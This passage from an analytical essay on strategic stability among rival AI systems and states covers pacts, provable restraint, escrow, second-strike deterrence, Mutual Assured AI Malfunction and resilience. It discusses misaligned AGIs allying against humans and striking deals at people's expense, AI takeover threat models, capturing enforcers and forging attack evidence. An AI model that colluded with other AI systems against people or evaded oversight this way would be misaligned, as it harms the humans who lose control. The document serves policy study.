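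The shell would have to be secure. If C finds a way around it, C can use A to attack B, however sincere A was about the agreement. Proving restraint therefore still requires security, but it could require less, since A's engineers would have to secure one shell instead of everything B owns. If each of ten systems in a pact had an independent 1 percent chance of being hijacked in a given year, the chance of at least one hijacking that year would be about 10 percent.

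### Pacts and jointly built systems

Shulman (2009) asked in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* how controlling software as capable as skilled humans would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. Some writers had pointed to the failures of nuclear nonproliferation as evidence that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to slow AI. One difference is that engineers can write a rule into an AI system about when it may act, while a bomb cannot control who uses it.

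FAR.AI suggests that AI systems could join a pact by making themselves provably incapable of attacking fellow signatories, which would take advantage of this difference. Outsiders would also have a reason to join, since signatories could still attack anyone outside the pact. FAR.AI adds that sufficiently capable systems might do their own research on how to cooperate. But if learned systems remain exploitable, as FAR.AI assumes here, a pact would need some part that attackers can't exploit, such as a conventional program around each network.

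Rivals could also build a single system to act for all of them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes superintelligent systems that create a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own, then give it all their resources. The systems would first have to write down their values exactly, which nobody can yet do for a trained network.

A weighted sum may not produce the compromise the parties expect. Suppose the joint system gives A's aims a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and divides the energy to maximize the weighted total. If each party values every unit of energy equally, A gets everything, because a unit adds 0.6 to the total when A has it and only 0.4 when B does. If the value to each party grows with the logarithm of its share, A gets 60 percent and B gets 40. The parties would need to agree on how to measure their values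 as well as on the weights.

Each rival would also be tempted to sabotage the joint system while it was being built, so that it favored that rival's aims. The essay suggests that cryptography might let the rivals approve the system only if it has the promised values. But cryptography can confirm only that they are all approving the same code, so they would still need a proof of what the code does.

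The essay's main concern is that if AI systems could prove their values to one another and people couldn't, the AI systems might make an agreement without people and at their expense. States, like people, have difficulty proving what they will do, so they need other ways to make their promises believable.

### How a state could make restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest compare ways for the United States to reassure its rivals. Spending money to show good faith doesn't work well. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would spend just as much and strike later. A public promise is better in principle, because breaking it would hurt the state that made it. But that harm has to outweigh the gain from domination, and a state that dominates everyone else may not care much about its reputation.

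Patell and Guest consider three more speculative arrangements, which they stress are far outside normal national security policy.

| Arrangement | How it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The state keeps valuable assets, such as AI chips, abroad, and loses them if it attacks | The deposit is too small, or the state takes it back by force |
| Active shields | The state's weapons work only in response to an attack | Someone fools the weapons, or the state builds others without the restriction |
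| Automatic degradation | The state's important systems shut down if it strikes first | A rival forges evidence of a first strike |

Chips suit escrow because the state could keep using them remotely for years while another country held them. The host country could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the intended victim at the same time. The deposit would have to be very large, though. In the threshold model, an attacker certain of a victory worth 50 would need to lose at least 30 from its deposit, more than peace is worth to it, before it preferred a peace worth 20.

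An active shield has to detect whether an attack has happened, but its owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapons, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Patell and Guest suggest that a simpler rule would be harder to cheat. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a certain country's airspace, so it would only need to detect its own location.

Automatic degradation has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. They returned in September 2025, although Russia and China disputed that this was valid. People still had to decide whether to report a violation. A fully automatic version would be faster, but much more dangerous if it made a mistake.

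Patell and Guest recommend combining several imperfect measures, since partial reassurance may be enough for an uncertain rival. They are much less hopeful if the rival is confident that the United States could and would dominate it.

### The enforcer becomes the best target

Anything powerful enough to enforce an agreement is also worth capturing. If A can forge evidence that B struck first, it could trigger an automatic shutdown that disables B's defenses. If A and B hand their resources to a joint system, an attacker could take all of those resources with a single exploit. If A captured the company that certifies attestation keys, it could vouch for any program it liked.

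A more valuable target also makes an attack worthwhile at a lower chance of success. In the threshold model, A attacks B only if its chance of success is above 40 percent when victory is worth 50. If capturing the enforcer is worth 100, because the enforcer also controls the resources of others, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The enforcer would have to be about twice as hard to defeat as B to deter A equally well.

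But an enforcer, like the guarantee processors described earlier, can be small enough to prove secure, and engineers can build it without any learned components. If it could only publish evidence of violations, there would also be less reason to capture it, but B would then have to punish violations itself.

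## Deterrence and resilience when flaws remain

Rivals have often lived in peace without proof that they were safe from one another. Almost anyone could kill a sleeping neighbor, companies could sabotage their competitors, and the United States and Russia have been able to destroy each other's cities for more than sixty years. This is the best evidence against the claim that coexistence needs provable security, but it may not apply to A and B, depending on what kept the peace.

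A murderer has to fear the police, the courts and the victim's relatives, and a company that sabotages a competitor can be sued and lose its customers. In both cases, someone the attack didn't reach can respond. *Welcome New Players*, a Foresight Institute book chapter on cooperation between humans and AI systems, points out that people's emotions also often give away their intentions, while an artificial agent might be able to fake anything.

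Nuclear states are more like A and B, because no police force protects them. Their peace has rested largely on the threat of retaliation.

### Retaliation that survives the attack

A state has second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after suffering a full attack. Even if its cities are defenseless, a few surviving missile submarines can make attacking it disastrous for the attacker. Nuclear deterrence therefore requires each side to protect only a small part of what it owns.

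*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be to justify a first strike. Let *s* be the chance that the strike destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of striking. If peace counts as zero, a strike pays only when victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike's chance of preventing retaliation, *s*, is 10 percent, victory must be worth more than 9,010 for striking to be the better choice. That threshold falls to about 11 when *s* is 99 percent and about 2 when it is 99.9 percent. A decisive exploit is dangerous because it pushes *s* toward 1.

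The same paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave the loser no credible second strike, because the winner would dominate in every domain. Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a full test in advance. The victim could also add decoys and choose hiding places at random.

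A cyberattack on the command system wouldn't be enough either. Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The victim could also keep critical systems off the network and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. But Fearon admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

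Software that hasn't been proven secure may even discourage attacks. As Fearon points out, a state that suspects its rival has penetrated its systems can't be confident that a complicated operation will work. If both sides worry about this, each has a reason not to start a war. If just one side could find and remove every intrusion, it would be freer to attack.

These arguments apply to B only if it has some equivalent of the submarines. If B controls its weapons through a network that A can enter, one exploit could disable both the network and the weapons. B needs a means of retaliation that has its own command system and enough physical parts that A can't rehearse the whole attack on a copy.

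A also has to believe that B can retaliate. In the same collection, Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, and those beliefs may be wrong. LawAI, a research organization, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world. It also argues that if AGI threatens deterrence, states will take great risks to preserve it, which endangers everyone no matter who wins.

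### Ten sites and one shared flaw

Suppose B spreads its means of retaliation over ten sites, and an attack by A has a 0.3 probability of disabling each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that A disables all ten is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.000006.

Now suppose that all ten sites run the same software, and there is a 5 percent chance that A knows a flaw that opens every one of them. The probability of losing them all becomes

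0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3<sup>10</sup>,

which is about 5 percent. The shared flaw accounts for almost all of the danger, so building more sites barely helps. Using different software helps a great deal. The table assumes that B divides its sites equally among its software systems, and that each system has its own independent 5 percent chance of such a flaw.

| Number of sites | Number of different software systems | Chance that B loses every site |
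|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% |

This could decide whether A attacks. By the first-strike formula above, with *I* at 1 and *D* at 1,000, attacking ten sites that share one software system is worthwhile if victory is worth more than about 19,000. With two systems, that threshold rises to about 365,000. A may also know which flaws it holds. It would then have a nearly certain attack in one case out of 20 if the sites share one system, but in only one out of 400 if they use two, because it would need a flaw in each.

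Real systems are rarely so independent. B's sites might have different software but the same chips, maintenance company or source of orders. Different programs can also share a weakness, as the Go programs did.

Having more sites also creates a danger if A can capture them instead of destroying them. If any one of the ten sites could launch B's weapons, A would have a 97 percent chance of capturing at least one. If B instead required five sites to agree before launching, A would have a 15 percent chance of capturing enough sites to launch the weapons itself and a 5 percent chance of capturing enough to stop B from launching them.

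A proof can reduce both dangers. Suppose B's engineers prove that the small program controlling the launch keys is secure, and this cuts the chance of a shared flaw from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. Ten sites all running this program would then be safer than ten sites divided between two unproven systems. B could leave most of its other software unproven and still deter A.

But B's retaliation system also has to detect an attack. B could program it to act if the main data centers stop sending signed messages for a week. That would work if A destroyed the data centers, but if A captured them, it could keep the messages going. B would need people or separate sensors to detect the capture, and the proof of the launch program wouldn't guarantee that they got it right.

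B could make its threat more credible by automating retaliation completely, which Mueller compares to the strategist Herman Kahn's doomsday machine. But a false alarm could then start a war that neither side wanted.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. If one state came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first disrupt its training secretly, then attack its computers openly, and bomb its data centers as a last resort. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes power supplies among the possible targets. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try for dominance.

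Hendrycks and Khoja list conditions that would make this arrangement more stable. States should discuss which projects they would consider intolerable and agree on responses that escalate from mild to severe. They should let one another monitor AI development, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

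MAIM therefore discourages some of the security that proofs could provide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Formal proofs might bring this about sooner if they became easy to produce.

Critics doubt that MAIM would work even while the projects remain vulnerable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it has little reason to stop. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence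 quickly enough could also block the attack meant to stop it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. It recommends drawing the line much earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to observe.

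In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI research advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage might also fail, and the state that attempted it would risk retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

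Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the standards of a different kind of deterrence. States would sabotage a threatening project before it was finished, so MAIM doesn't depend on surviving a first strike. It also doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, because the fear of losing the project can deter a state no matter who would attack it. They say most projections put the time from intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals time to act. Vague red lines can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid.

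They also argue that delaying a project is useful even if it isn't stopped. A state that has to protect itself against sabotage has less to spend on research, and one that refuses all inspections reveals something about its intentions. In their view, the danger of escalation comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

The reply about delay is convincing if the parties use the time to reach an agreement. The reply about identifying the saboteur is weaker, because the victim may retaliate against the wrong state.

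MAIM is also a poor fit for A and B, which are already running. To stop A's hidden search for exploits, B would have to attack A itself, which is what their agreement was meant to prevent.

### Finding the attacker

Suppose retaliation would do 50 units of harm to A, but B has only a 20 percent chance of identifying A as the attacker and otherwise does nothing. A's expected punishment is then 10 units. B could make up for this by threatening five times as much harm, but mistaken retaliation would then also do five times as much harm.

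A third system, C, might want A and B to fight. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. If C attacked B while imitating A, C could get rid of two rivals with one small attack.

Large attacks are harder to disguise. Mueller notes that no state could bomb American data centers anonymously, while attacks subtle enough to hide may do less damage. A decisive exploit has to reach B's backups, weapons and operators, which should leave a lot of evidence. But the attack might also destroy the evidence, so B should keep copies of its security records with parties that A can't easily reach. These copies make B's threat to retaliate more credible without making B more dangerous to anyone else.

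Threats work poorly against attackers with little to lose. Fearon worries less about wars between nuclear powers than about AI giving individuals and small groups access to biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Such attackers may have no territory to threaten and may not care whether they survive. Deterrence between A and B could therefore hold while a much weaker attacker exploited one of B's flaws.

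Deterrence can also fail when nobody intends an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state monitoring its rival's AI work could miss a real advance or mistake normal activity for a threat. When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one suspicious event in 10,000 is a real attack, and B's detector catches 99 percent of attacks but also flags 1 percent of harmless events. Out of 10,000 events, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and one real attack. If B struck back at every alarm, it would soon start a war by mistake.

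### Recovering instead of retaliating

False alarms matter much less if B responds by disconnecting its critical machines and switching to backups. Fast recovery can also prevent an exploit from being decisive. Suppose A can shut down all of B's data centers at once but needs three days to seize them. A wins if B takes a week to restart, but if B can restart in six hours, A has only revealed its exploit.

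Backups must survive the attack and be free of whatever made it possible. If A entered B's systems three months ago, last week's backup may contain a program that A hid there. B should keep copies from many dates on media that nobody can overwrite. But even a copy from before the break-in may have the original flaw, so A could attack again. B also needs a reduced system, built on different or proven software, to keep essential services running while B finds and fixes the flaw.

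This reduced system is another good candidate for proof. It has to read the backups, check their fingerprints and restart the machines in a safe order, all of which engineers can specify exactly. A mistake in a recovery program is also less dangerous than one in a program that launches weapons. However, restarting the software won't rebuild B's factories and power stations if they have been destroyed.

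Physical separation protects the backups and the recovery system. A can't send a malicious message to a machine with no network connection, but somebody still has to carry data to it, and that data could contain malware. Stuxnet reached centrifuges not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive. B can reduce this risk by limiting what anyone may carry in and requiring several people to approve it.

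Some of MAIM's critics would rather rely on resilience than on threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress and avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse and protect their AI infrastructure and prepare to keep society running after an attack. Mazarr argues that this is closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is, because peace at that time came from each side's ability to retaliate, not from constant threats to attack first.

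Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single advance should leave a rival helpless. That may be true of whole economies, but the jump in Firefox's security fixes in 2026 suggests it is less likely to be true of software. A sudden advance in finding flaws might be enough for A to leave its rival helpless.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's new military capabilities. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. RAND argued in July 2026 that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and more likely to spread between systems.

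Mueller points out that a small chance of success won't discourage an attacker who loses almost nothing by failing. If B relied only on resilience measures such as backups, A could try a new exploit every day without being punished. B therefore also needs some way to retaliate, even if only by cutting off trade.

### When one failure is enough

Some writers argue that resilience can't save a defender, because an attacker needs to win in only one domain, whether software, biology, persuasion or a new weapon. If B has an independent 95 percent chance of holding each of five domains, its chance of holding all five is only 77 percent. Extra layers of cybersecurity won't help if A can win with an engineered disease. A defensive AI may also have to obey laws that an attacker ignores, such as rules against taking over other people's computers.

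Mueller similarly argues that an attacker can choose among an AI project's data centers, power lines, software and staff, so protecting only some of them may achieve little.

The argument is correct if success in one domain is enough for victory. But second-strike capability makes that less likely. If A takes over every computer B has connected to a network, A still has to deal with weapons that don't depend on those computers. A disease that kills B's staff may not stop B's machines. B doesn't have to hold every domain if A can win only by succeeding in several at once.

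B should therefore first find and fix any weakness where one successful attack would be enough. If persuading one official could disable both B's software and its weapons, B should divide that official's authority. If every domain depends on one program, proving that program secure is worth a great deal of effort.

### Many systems or one

B could also rely on allies. Suppose ten equally powerful systems agree to unite against any attacker. If A conquers B and keeps everything B had, A holds 20 percent of the total power, against 80 percent for the rest. With only three systems, A would hold two-thirds. A large coalition can therefore deter attacks that B couldn't deter alone.

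The coalition has to act, though, and each member may prefer to leave the fighting to the others. The coalition could also use its combined power to rob a member. If all ten systems run the same software, A may be able to disable the whole coalition with one exploit.

The Foresight Institute wants to build on this mutual restraint. It describes civilization as a network of people and institutions with different aims, which cooperate because they benefit and none is strong enough to ignore the rest. It hopes that AI systems can join this network and keep one another in check. Its main precedent is the US Constitution, which limits each official's powers and sets institutions against one another without requiring any of them to have perfect aims.

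This plan depends on secure computing. The Foresight Institute wants computer security that doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is, and uses the verified kernel seL4 as a model. The kernel enforces a few simple rules, and specialized programs cooperate within them. In the physical world, systems would watch one another for signs of attack. But security alone isn't enough, according to the chapter, because a program can misuse access its owner deliberately gave it, so incentives and monitoring have to cover what the access rules miss.

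The parties would need strong guarantees about the common rules, but they could leave most of their other software unproven. Running the same kernel on every system conflicts with the advice to use different software, because a flaw that the proof doesn't cover could affect them all. The parties could reduce that risk by using several kernels, each with its own proof and running on different chips.

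Trade gives rivals another reason not to fight. Suppose that in a day A can make ten chips or solve ten research problems, while B can make two chips or solve eight problems. A is better at both, but they both gain if A gives B a chip in return for two solved problems. A could have solved only one problem in the time it took to make the chip, and B could have solved four in the time it would have needed to make one itself. The Foresight Institute argues that even an AI that surpassed people at everything might benefit from trading with them in this way.

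Trade prevents an attack only if conquest would destroy some of the benefits of trading. Conquered people may stop cooperating willingly, but A might be able to copy B's software and run it on B's machines. A would then have everything B used to sell, without paying for it. B can make conquest less profitable by encrypting its most valuable knowledge and storing the keys in hardware that erases them during an attack. A would then gain more by trading with B than by attacking and making that knowledge unreadable.

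Finally, the rivalry could end if one system conquers the others or they all merge. No other powerful party would be left to exploit the remaining system's flaws, and there would be no agreement to enforce. But if that system's aims were bad, nobody would be strong enough to correct it. An error or a rebellion inside it could also affect everything at once.

Trying to create such a system could also start the war it was meant to prevent. The Foresight Institute warns that rivals who merely believe a takeover is coming have a reason to strike first. A voluntary merger would be less threatening, but each party would have to give up its independent means of retaliation before it could know how the new system would treat it.
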